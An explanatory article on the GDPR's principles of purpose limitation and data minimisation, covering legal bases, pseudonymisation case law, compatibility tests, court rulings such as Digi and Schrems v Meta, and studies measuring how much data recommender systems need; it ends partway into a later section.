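# The GDPR's principles of data minimisation, purpose limitation and transparency: how they work, how they spread, and how they have fared against AI

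## Personal data, controllers and the principles of Article 5

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the European Union's main law on what organisations may do with information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies and public bodies established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover purely personal or household use. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine those who break it.

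Most of the law's detailed duties are based on a short list of principles in Article 5. Purpose limitation stops an organisation from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Data minimisation limits it to the data it needs. Transparency requires it to tell people what it is doing with their data. AI developers have made all three harder to uphold by training their models on huge collections of text and images, much of it about identifiable people who shared it for different reasons.

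### A customer, an app and an agency

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a woman named Marta buys running shoes through a shopping app, her personal data include her name and address, her phone's identifier, the shoes she looked at but did not buy, and the app's guess that she will want a new pair by spring. Making that guess automatically is profiling. Marta is the data subject, the person the data are about. Processing means any operation on the data, including collecting, storing, analysing and deleting them.

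The company behind the app is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the data. If it hires an outside agency to analyse its orders, the agency is a processor as long as it follows the company's instructions. If the agency starts using the orders for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. Two companies that decide why and how to process the data together are joint controllers, and Marta can exercise her rights against either of them.

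A person can be "identifiable" without being named. The national authorities issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft from July 2026, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. An advertising firm that recognises Marta's phone by its particular mix of browser, screen size and time zone has identified her, even if it never learns her name.

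Information can relate to a person without being explicitly about them. The EDPB accepts a link through content, purpose or effect, and gives the example of a taxi firm that collects the location of its cars to plan better routes. The location data also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers.

### The list in Article 5

Article 5 contains six principles on the handling of data and a seventh on proof:

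- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal basis, must deal fairly with people and must be open about what it does.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and does not put them to incompatible uses.
- Data minimisation: it holds data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: it keeps data up to date where necessary and promptly corrects or erases wrong ones.
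- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it guards data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it answers for all of this and must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

The word "purposes" appears in four of the seven principles: purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy and storage limitation. A controller that manages to state its purpose loosely therefore also loosens the limits on how much data it may use and how long it may keep them.

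The accountability principle puts the burden of proof on the controller. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a 2023 case about Meta that the controller must prove that it collects data for specified purposes and processes them lawfully, fairly and transparently. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft about the legal basis known as legitimate interests, build on that ruling. Other articles require the controller to keep a record of its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and the recipients, and to be able to show that a person consented if it relies on consent. So when an authority asks why the app stores Marta's date of birth, the company needs a documented reason, even if nobody has complained.

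### Older than the web

Little on this list was new in 2016. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, worried about the files that agencies were moving onto mainframe computers, proposed a code of fair information practices that already included purpose limitation and transparency. The code had five rules. There should be no secret systems of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it. They should be able to stop information given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They should be able to correct errors. Organisations keeping such records should make sure they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

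The OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, issued non-binding guidelines in 1980 with eight principles, including limits on collection, a duty to specify purposes, and accountability. Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in January 1981, bound the states that ratified it and required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for their purposes. The EU's 1995 data protection directive kept that phrase, added a list of legal bases, and left each member state to write its own law. The GDPR replaced those national laws with a single text that applies directly. It also tightened "not excessive" to "limited to what is necessary" and required controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

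Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995, three months before the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive. The rules developed around organisations that kept a file on each person for a known use. A company can now record every tap in its shopping app and find uses for the data afterwards, and much of the difficulty in applying Article 5 today comes from that difference.

### Six legal bases

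Lawfulness, the opening word of Article 5's list, sends the controller to Article 6. Any processing needs at least one of the six legal bases there:

| Legal basis | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person agrees to one or more specific purposes | Marta accepts personalised adverts |
| Contract | Processing necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to prepare one at their request | The app uses her address to deliver the shoes |
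| Legal obligation | Processing that a law requires of the controller | The company keeps invoices for the tax office |
| Vital interests | Processing necessary to protect someone's life or similar interests | A hospital looks up an unconscious patient |
| Public task | Work in the public interest or under official authority | A city keeps its register of residents |
| Legitimate interests | Processing necessary for a lawful interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh | The app checks payments for fraud |

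None of the legal bases ranks above the others. Each purpose needs its own basis, which the controller must choose before processing begins. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Marta must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. If the app refuses to sell her shoes unless she also agrees to processing that the sale does not require, that weighs heavily against treating her consent as freely given. Article 9 also bans the processing of special category data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception from a closed list applies, such as explicit consent.

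Five of the six bases contain the word "necessary", and the authorities read it strictly. Many online shops, for example, make customers open an account before they can pay. The EDPB accepts in a consultation draft, *Recommendations 2/2025 on the legal basis for requiring the creation of user accounts* (2025), that shops may have a commercial interest in this. It still concludes that compulsory accounts will generally be unlawful outside a few cases such as subscriptions, according to the law firm BCLP in *Guest Checkout Wins* (2025). A shop can sell a pair of shoes without a lasting account, so the account is not necessary for the sale.

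### Legitimate interests, step by step

Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis, and companies use it when asking everybody for consent is impractical. The 1995 directive had a nearly identical clause. Public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. Everyone else must pass three tests before the processing begins and record the result.

The controller starts by naming an interest. The EDPB defines an interest as the broader benefit the controller seeks, such as promoting its products, and a purpose as the specific reason for processing, such as sending adverts. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and present, so a controller cannot collect data just in case they prove useful later. In October 2024, the Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest, in a dispute over a Dutch tennis association that had passed members'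 details to sponsors for payment.

The next test is necessity. Suppose the app wants to keep a log of device identifiers and failed payments to catch people using stolen cards. If it could catch them just as effectively in a less intrusive way, such as by keeping the log for three months instead of five years, the five-year log fails the test, even if the fraud is real.

In the last step, balancing, the company weighs its interest against the interests and fundamental rights of its customers. It considers the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, what they could reasonably expect, and any extra safeguards. Shoppers probably expect a fraud check, but they may not expect it to lock them out of other shops. The necessity and balancing steps can overlap in practice, because judging whether a less intrusive method would be enough already involves some weighing. An EDPB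 digest of decided cases found that most controllers in it went wrong at the balancing step, PPC Land reports in *EDPB's damning digest*. Cases that reach an authority are not a representative sample of controllers, but the result suggests that balancing is the hardest part of the test to get right on paper.

Even if the company passes the test, Article 21 of the GDPR lets Marta object at any time on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It has to repeat for Marta alone the balancing it first did for customers in general, this time against a higher standard and with the burden of proof on the company. If she objects to direct marketing, she needs no reason and the company must always stop. The right to object also applies to processing under the public-task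 basis.

### When data stop being personal

None of these duties apply to anonymous data, so any company holding a large dataset has much to gain if its data counts as anonymous. Courts and regulators have argued about when data qualifies.

Pseudonymisation means replacing direct identifiers so that nobody can attribute the data to a person without extra information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. This information may be a lookup table or a secret key (EDPB, 2025). If the app swaps Marta's name for the code 48213 and locks away the table that connects the two, it has pseudonymised her orders. The orders remain personal data for the company, but it is harder to decide whether they are personal data for a recipient who gets them without the table.

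The EDPB (2025) held in its January 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation that data are still personal if somebody could attribute them to a person using additional information, even, according to the EDPB summary, when another party keeps that information. The law firm Garrigues says authorities had long tended towards this reading and companies had followed them because it was safer. But the Court of Justice had already taken a narrower view in cases about the changing IP addresses of website visitors (*Breyer*) and vehicle identification numbers (*Scania*), treating the numbers as personal data only for those able to link them to an individual.

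The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually cited as *EDPS v SRB*, addressed this question. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to consider in 2017 whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It invited their comments and passed some of them, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was working on a valuation. Several people who had submitted comments complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled his decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025.

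Each side won on some points. The Court held that personal opinions relate to the people who express them, without further analysis, because they are so closely tied to those people's thinking. On the main question, it agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because pseudonymisation can effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. Deloitte could benefit from this only if it could neither undo the codes nor identify the commenters by cross-checking other information, as Data Protection Report notes in *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). But the SRB could identify the people whose comments it collected. Its duty to inform them arose at collection and was to be judged from its own position, so it should have told them about Deloitte whether or not the data were personal data for Deloitte.

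The case concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling carries over to companies, as Baker Botts argues in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. The Court of Justice sent the dispute back to the General Court. The EDPB intervened in support of the Supervisor, and the European Commission in support of the SRB (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). Two months after the judgment, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that legislators are still negotiating.

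How much a recipient benefits from the Court's approach depends on what it does with the data. The EDPB's draft of July 2026 accepts that approach and gives two examples. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the data are personal for both, even if the agency doesn't know the customers' names. In the second, a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that decides for itself what to study. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on what it could find out. If it cannot identify anyone, it holds anonymous data and owes the patients nothing under the GDPR, while the hospital remains fully bound. The patients' protection then depends largely on how well the hospital coded the records.

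Data are personal if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Some risk of identification can remain without making data personal, as long as it is insignificant in reality because identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break the law. The EDPB does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition. It also holds that if the recipient will probably pass the data on, and one cannot rule out that the next holder has the means to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient too. This is a low threshold, and a company that trades in coded data would often meet it.

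The draft offers controllers three criteria for checking a dataset. No record may have a unique combination of values belonging to one person, nobody may be able to link the data to other information about that person, and nobody may be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. Data that fail any of them need more analysis but may still be anonymous. The inference criterion is subtler than the others because any useful statistics let people guess things about strangers. To check whether a conclusion about someone depends on their records, a controller can delete all of those records from the original dataset and run the same anonymisation process again. If the new output supports the conclusion equally well, the conclusion comes from the population at large, and the original output reveals nothing from that person's records.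 If only the original output supports it, the conclusion depends on their records.

Anonymisation is itself processing, so the controller needs a legal basis for it and must tell people about it. Anonymised data can become personal again as re-identification techniques improve and more outside data become available. Once the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, all the duties of Article 5 apply again.

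## Purpose limitation: fixing a purpose and testing reuse

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires a controller's purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate" and limits how far the controller may later depart from them. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains both requirements in detail. It was issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that the EDPB replaced in 2018. The opinion interprets the 1995 directive and is not binding, but the GDPR kept the directive's wording on this point almost unchanged.

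### Stating the purpose

A purpose is specified if it is precise enough for someone to tell which processing it covers. The controller must specify the purpose no later than when it collects the data. The Article 29 Working Party considered "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually too vague without more detail.

How much detail a statement of purpose needs depends on the situation. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers who signed up for it can simply say that it will use their addresses only for the catalogue. A large online retailer that analyses its customers to personalise offers must explain how it processes their data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile them. A longer notice is not necessarily more specific, and a legalistic text full of disclaimers can leave readers worse informed. A controller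 also may not use one broad purpose to cover activities that have little to do with each other.

The purpose must also be explicit. The controller has to express it so that its staff, its processors, the authorities and the people concerned all understand it in the same way. Sometimes the context makes the purpose clear enough. A customer who orders a heating system knows why the installer wants her address, but the installer has to tell her if it also plans to send her advertisements. A company that states its purpose badly or misleadingly is still limited in how it can use the data. The authorities will work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

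To be "legitimate", a purpose must have one of the six legal bases and also comply with the law in general, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. The Working Party gives the example of a shop that secretly varies its discounts so that white customers pay more than Asian ones. A notice saying that the shop uses loyalty-card data for marketing would not make that purpose legitimate.

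### Five factors and a loyalty card

Anything a controller does with data after collecting them, including storing them, counts as further processing. If the controller is still pursuing the original purpose, it does not need to test compatibility. If it has a new purpose, it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), unless the person consents to the new purpose or a law provides for it. Such a law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain important interests, such as public security.

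The test lists five factors: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people, and the safeguards. The list is open, so the controller must also consider anything else relevant. The Working Party had proposed a similar list of four factors in 2013.

Suppose Marta has a supermarket loyalty card. When she signed up, the supermarket told her it would record her purchases to calculate her discounts. It now wants to sell the records, with names, to a health insurer that will use them to set premiums. It also wants to use the records to forecast how much stock each branch will need.

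The link between two purposes depends more on their substance than on similar wording. Forecasting is a normal part of running the shop where Marta earns and spends her discounts, but setting insurance premiums is unrelated to running the shop.

The context includes Marta's relationship with the supermarket and what a reasonable customer in her position would expect. The test is stricter if people had little choice about handing over their data. Marta could have shopped without a card, which helps the supermarket's case slightly. Hardly anyone would be surprised that the supermarket tracks what it sells, but few shoppers expect it to pass their receipts to an insurer.

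The controller must consider the nature of the data, paying particular attention to special category data and criminal records. One receipt for chocolate or beer is not sensitive, but several years of receipts may suggest a pregnancy or a drinking problem. The Article 29 Working Party discussed a supermarket that searched its loyalty-card records for people who bought a lot of alcohol or fatty food and posted them health advice as part of a government campaign. The Working Party thought the sensitive inferences pointed towards incompatibility, despite the good intentions. The insurer wants Marta's records to make this kind of inference, whereas a stock forecast uses the same records without drawing conclusions about anybody's health.

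The consequences can be good or bad, and include distress as well as financial loss. The insurer may charge Marta more or refuse to cover her, and she may never find out why. A bad stock forecast, by contrast, might leave her without her usual yoghurt. Benefits to the people concerned count in favour of reuse. For instance, the Working Party thought a vehicle registry could probably give owners' details to a manufacturer that needed to recall dangerous cars.

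Safeguards, such as encryption and pseudonymisation, can make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the test. In another of the Working Party's examples, a transport department uses a phone company's location data to find the roads where drivers speed. Customers would not expect this use, and location data are fairly sensitive. But the company effectively anonymises the data before handing them over, which removes most of the concern. For its forecast, the supermarket can similarly remove names and card numbers and keep only weekly totals for each branch. It cannot do this for the insurer, which must match the records to its policyholders.

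The forecast therefore passes the test comfortably, and the sale to the insurer fails it. The Working Party also described what it called a borderline case, in which a council wanted to search its records of housing grants for addresses with many claimants, because these might be illegally converted flats without fire protection. Tenants would not expect this and might face penalties, but the search could also save their lives. The Working Party suggested that the council warn tenants and give them time to act before passing on their data.

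### After the test

If the new purpose is incompatible, the reuse is unlawful unless the supermarket's customers consent or a specific law allows it. The supermarket cannot justify the sale on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in making money from its records. The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let controllers reuse data for an incompatible purpose on any legal basis except legitimate interests. The Article 29 Working Party objected that this would erode purpose limitation, and the final law has no such clause.

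The consent has to be genuine. The Working Party compared two companies that wanted to use customers' photographs for promotion. A small tour operator asked the people in its trekking pictures for permission and used only the photos of those who agreed. A dominant photo-sharing site, which had promised users control over who saw their pictures, gave them 30 days to remove the photos and treated everyone else as having consented to any use. The Working Party thought the tour operator's reuse was compatible with the original purpose, but that the consent the site relied on was unlikely to be enough. The same problem has returned with platforms that train AI models on old posts.

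A controller that passes the compatibility test does not need a separate legal basis for the new purpose, according to recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble. The Working Party had treated compatibility and legal basis as two conditions that every use must meet. For research, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, take a middle position, under which the controller must still check that the reuse is lawful but can often rely on the original basis. Compatible reuse must still comply with the other principles of Article 5, as a Hungarian company found.

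### Digi and the forgotten copy

After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It did not delete the copy after fixing the problem. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the security hole, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian authority found that Digi had violated purpose limitation and storage limitation, and fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000).

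Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) how to interpret the two principles. The CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) deals with them separately.

Digi said that it had made the copy to keep subscribers' data accessible until it corrected the errors, so the purpose had never changed. The authority said that testing was a new purpose. The Court told the Budapest judges to compare testing and error correction with the original purpose, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts. It looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" and found one, because errors in a customer database can disrupt the service that customers pay for. Customers could also have expected such tests. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the tests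 harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the Court left the final check on these points to the Budapest judges.

Digi had, however, kept the copy for nearly 18 months, which it explained as an oversight. The CJEU held that the explanation was irrelevant and that a controller may not keep such a copy for longer than it needs for the tests and corrections.

The judgment is fairly favourable to companies, since it lets them use customer data for ordinary troubleshooting without asking every customer first. But the purpose that justifies making a copy also limits how long the company may keep it. If the supermarket copies Marta's records to build its forecast, it should decide at the start when to delete the copy.

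### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), reusing data for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89, which requires safeguards for the people concerned. If anonymous data are enough for the work, the controller must use them. Otherwise, the safeguards may include pseudonymisation.

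Authorities and advisers have disagreed about how automatic this allowance is. The Article 29 Working Party refused to treat the directive's version as a general permission and wanted controllers to weigh all the circumstances, as with any other reuse. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from an EU-funded project on research ethics and law, also tells researchers to consider the five factors of Article 6(4). The EDPB's draft of April 2026 proposes a simpler rule, under which the law presumes that research is compatible and the controller can skip the test. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), the draft follows years of differing national approaches. It was open for comments until 25 June 2026.

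The easier it is for researchers to reuse data, the more companies gain from calling their work research. The GDPR's recitals favour a broad reading that includes privately funded research and technological development. The EDPB accepts this but insists that the research be genuinely scientific, and offers six signs of it:

- a systematic method
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- results that others can check
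- researchers who are qualified and independent
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

If a project has all six, the controller may presume that it is scientific research. Otherwise the controller has to justify calling it that. For-profit projects can qualify. In the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial qualifies, as does an AI start-up's study of bias in generative models, carried out with a university and published after peer review. A retailer's analysis of its online customers to plan its marketing does not qualify, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees the results, and the only aim is commercial.

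Much corporate research falls between these examples. A company laboratory might have qualified staff and sound methods, while its managers choose the questions and keep most of the results secret. The draft allows some secrecy to protect intellectual property, but it also calls for researchers to be free to define their questions and publish their findings. A company could argue either way about whether such work counts as scientific research, and it would make the initial judgment itself. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR itself.

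Companies may find statistics an easier route. The Article 29 Working Party counted commercial work such as website analytics and market research as statistics, so the supermarket's forecast could qualify even though it is not science. The condition, which the Working Party called functional separation, is that nobody may use the data to take measures or decisions about the individuals in them, good or bad, unless those individuals have specifically agreed. The supermarket may therefore learn that ice cream sales rise on Fridays, but it may not use this allowance to send Marta a voucher because she buys a lot of ice cream.

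### Uses discovered afterwards

Article 5(1)(b) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, but in large-scale data analysis a company often collects records, searches them for patterns and only then learns how it can use them. It therefore cannot specify those uses at collection, and "future research" is too vague to count as a specified purpose. Asking millions of customers for consent later is expensive, and those who reply may differ from those who do not, which can distort the results.

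In *Incompatible*, the legal scholar Zarsky (2017) concludes that the GDPR does not fit big data, and names purpose specification as one of four concepts responsible. He expects that either many of the GDPR's provisions will quickly become irrelevant, or companies will obey them and do worse analysis, which would hold back innovation in Europe without necessarily giving people more privacy.

In 2013, the Article 29 Working Party distinguished between companies that look for trends in personal data and companies that are interested in individuals. A company looking for trends can often reuse its data if it keeps the analysis functionally separate from decisions about people. A company that wants to predict what a particular customer will do, and act on that prediction, almost always needs the customer's consent.

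Two of the Working Party's examples, both involving companies that find patterns in past purchases, show how consent and openness can affect whether reuse is compatible with the original purpose. In the first, a department store uses loyalty-card data to predict which customers are pregnant and sends them matching advertisements, having told them only that it may use the data for marketing. The father of a teenage girl complains about the advertisements and then learns that she is three months pregnant. The Working Party saw strong signs of incompatibility in this case. In the second, a gardening chain offers a customer a discount on a lawnmower just as her old one is wearing out. She had chosen personalised offers, could have kept her basic discount without them, and can read how the chain calculates them. The Working Party saw much less of a problem with this use.

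In *Regime Change?*, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) are also less pessimistic than Zarsky. They find the GDPR's rules on purpose and retention mixed for big data, but identify a surprising exception that could permit it on a much larger scale and gives member states some discretion. The allowance for research and statistics fits this description, since Article 89 lets member states relax several individual rights for such work.

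These replies weaken Zarsky's claim of incompatibility, because a company can look for unexpected patterns without breaking the rule. His prediction that the rule would become irrelevant also looks too strong after *Digi*, and California now enforces its own purpose limits. The drawback he describes remains, however. Suppose the supermarket's analysts find that a pattern of painkiller purchases often precedes a serious illness, and that Marta's receipts match it. They could publish the pattern for doctors to use, but under the Working Party's approach they could not warn Marta unless she had already agreed to let the supermarket study her purchases for signs of illness.

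## Data minimisation: the necessity test and how to measure it

Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the controller's purpose. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, treat these as separate requirements. Relevance rules out data with no bearing on the purpose. For example, a customer's date of birth is of little use for recommending products, though they point out that it would be relevant to astrological recommendations. Adequacy can require more data. If a system makes poor predictions for a small group because it has little data about that group, the controller may need to collect more to treat the group fairly.

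Most disputes concern the last requirement, necessity. As with legitimate interests, the question is whether a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose about as well. Recital 39 adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, so sometimes it should process none. If the controller does need personal data, it can still be less intrusive in many ways. Marta's shoe app, for instance, could ask for her age band instead of her birthday, or let fewer employees see her birthday.

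Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), applies the same test to how long data is kept, which is why Digi could make its test database but not keep it. The GDPR sets no general deadline, so the controller has to choose its own periods for deletion or review, and these can differ for different data about the same person. Tax law may oblige the shoe company to keep Marta's invoice for years, but that doesn't justify keeping the list of shoes she looked at.

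Article 25 applies the test from the design stage. When a controller chooses its systems, and again while it runs them, it must take measures that put the principles into practice, such as pseudonymisation. It may consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Its default settings must also limit processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access. If the app needs Marta's location only when she looks for a nearby branch, tracking at other times should be off by default.

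### A courtesy title and a lifetime of clicks

Two recent judgments of the Court of Justice apply the test to very different amounts of data. The case involving less data concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French railway tickets online and required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBT association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021, as SCL's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) recounts. Mousse then went to France's Council of State, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

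The railway company wanted to know its customers' titles so that it could address them in the customary way. In January 2025 the Court held that collecting titles was "not objectively indispensable", particularly for personalising commercial messages (CJEU, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The company could instead use a greeting that works for everybody. The Court also told the French judges to consider the risk of discrimination based on gender identity if the company relied on legitimate interests rather than the contract.

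Some services may still justify the question, such as a night train with a women-only compartment, but the company can ask only the passengers who want to book that compartment. The Council of State has since applied the ruling to prohibit the blanket requirement, according to Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms*.

The other case concerned nearly all the data a social network can collect about a person. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to Meta's use of his data for advertising on Facebook. 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024) explains that some of the data came from "plug-ins", Meta code embedded in other companies' websites, including sites for gay users. Schrems had accepted Facebook's terms of use.

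In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it has obtained, on its platform or elsewhere, for targeted advertising without a time limit or without distinguishing between types of data. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to collect other data about his orientation outside Facebook and analyse them to choose his advertisements.

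Schrems's organisation noyb, in *CJEU* (2024), described the result as "massively limiting" the use of personal data for online advertising. The judgment does rule out keeping everything forever, but the Court set no time limit, listed no permitted data types, and left national courts to judge what is proportionate. Meta could delete clicks after one year, or after five, and argue that it had complied. To choose between those periods, a court would need to know how much worse the advertising gets without the older clicks. Computer scientists have tried to measure this kind of loss.

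### Necessity as a formula

Their usual approach turns the legal question into an optimisation problem. Let D be all the data a controller has and S a part of it. Let L be the error of the controller's system, such as the share of its recommendations that customers dislike. The task is then to

minimise |S|, choosing S from within D, subject to L(S) − L(D) ≤ ε.

Here |S| is the amount of data kept, and ε is the tolerance, the largest loss in performance that the controller must accept. Any data outside the smallest S that meets the condition are unnecessary.

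To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Marta's app can use three kinds of data to suggest shoes, and its engineers count the bad suggestions for every possible combination:

| Data used | Bad suggestions per 100 | Loss compared with using everything |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, clicks and date of birth | 20 | 0 |
| Purchases and clicks | 20 | 0 |
| Purchases and date of birth | 24 | 4 |
| Clicks and date of birth | 27 | 7 |
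| Purchases only | 25 | 5 |
| Clicks only | 28 | 8 |
| Date of birth only | 40 | 20 |

If ε is 2, the app needs both purchases and clicks, because no single kind of data keeps the loss that low. If ε is 5, purchases alone are enough, and the app must drop the clicks. The date of birth is unnecessary in both cases. Whether the app needs clicks therefore depends on ε, and the GDPR does not set a value for it.

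The choice of L matters just as much. Biega and colleagues tie the purpose to a performance measure, which is more precise than the vague aims that the authorities reject. A company that measures success by the time people spend in its app will find different data necessary from one that measures it by how many shoes customers return.

The formula also leaves out the sensitivity of the data, which is part of the legal test. It counts every entry equally, so keeping two clicks on a pair of sandals scores worse than keeping one medical diagnosis. A lawyer would usually consider the diagnosis worse, and the distinction between types of data in the Schrems judgment supports this view. Researchers can partly fix the problem by giving sensitive entries more weight, but someone has to choose the weights.

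The smallest set is also hard to find in practice. An engineer can test all seven combinations of three kinds of data, but a customer's 60 recorded purchases have more than a billion billion possible subsets. The experiments therefore use shortcuts that find a small set without proving that it is the smallest.

### How many film ratings does a recommender need?

Biega and colleagues tested the idea on film recommendations. They took about 2,500 MovieLens users, each with at least 45 ratings, and left the data of 70% of them untouched. For each of the other 30%, they set aside some ratings as a test and gave the system only 1, 3, 7, 15 or at most 100 of the rest. They tried several ways of choosing these ratings, including picking them at random, taking the most recent, and taking those for the most frequently rated films.

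They then compared two standard recommendation methods. One predicts a user's ratings from those of users with similar tastes. The other, matrix factorisation, represents each user and film as a short list of numbers learned from the whole dataset. They mainly measured error by root mean square error, roughly the typical gap between a predicted and an actual rating on a scale from half a star to five stars.

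With only seven randomly chosen ratings per person, and about 90% of the available ratings withheld, the error of matrix factorisation rose by 0.025 of a star, from 0.818 to 0.843. The error of the similar-users method rose more, from 0.915 to 1.013, but choosing widely rated films instead of random ones reduced it to 0.966.

It is easy to read too much into these small losses. In the untouched part of the data, 61% of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars, so a system can guess fairly well while knowing almost nothing about someone. Matrix factorisation had an error of 0.876 with a single rating. The system also had complete histories for most other users, which an ordinary company would lack if it minimised everybody's data at once.

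Averages also hid large losses for individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish a definition that limits the average loss across all users from one that limits the loss for each user separately. The second allows much less deletion, because the loss to the worst-affected person determines how much data can be deleted. Characteristics such as the number of ratings or the variety of genres only partly explained who lost out. The researchers warn that minorities may be at particular risk, since a system with data on few people like them needs more information from each one to serve them equally well, so they would have to give up more privacy.

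In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) took the individual approach further. They looked for the smallest history that preserved a set share of each user's recommendation quality, instead of giving every user the same quota. One of their methods starts with the full history, repeatedly removes the item whose loss reduces quality least, and stops when any further removal would push quality below the target. They ran it and several alternatives on data from Netflix, MovieLens and a music collection.

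With 98% of the original quality as the target, the best methods reduced the histories to between 15.5% and 67.3% of their original size, depending on the dataset and the recommendation model. With a target of 100%, almost no data could be removed in most cases, and EASE, the more accurate of the two models, needed at least 97.8% of it. A regulator who accepted "no loss at all" as the standard would therefore let such a company keep nearly all its data, but requiring the company to accept a 2% loss could make it delete about a third or more.

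The results also depended heavily on the model. On MovieLens at the 98% target, EASE needed 60.8% of the data, while a simpler model, ItemKNN, needed only 15.5%. But each target was relative to the model's own performance, so this doesn't mean companies should switch to ItemKNN. On the Netflix data, EASE gave better rankings with about half of each history than ItemKNN did with all of it. The law requires companies to use the least data that will serve the purpose, but to apply that here, one would first have to decide how good the recommendations need to be.

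Long histories were easier to shrink than short ones, presumably because they contain more repetition, but even equally long histories varied a lot in how much they could be shrunk. On the Netflix data, the removal method needed more than 6,000 runs of EASE per history to find the right subset. Leysen and colleagues conclude that substantial reductions are technically feasible but that a universal standard of necessity would be difficult to implement.

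### Less data and almost the same risk

Biega and colleagues also checked how easily someone could pick a person out of the reduced data. With up to 100 ratings per user, an attacker needed to know an average of 1.55 of a person's ratings to single them out. Keeping only seven random ratings per user, which deleted nine tenths of the ratings, raised that average only to 1.89.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues investigated this gap more thoroughly in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024). Their algorithms could keep or hide each detail about each person separately, so a bank's model might see one customer's age and another's account balance. They then trained a model on the remaining data and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on all the data.

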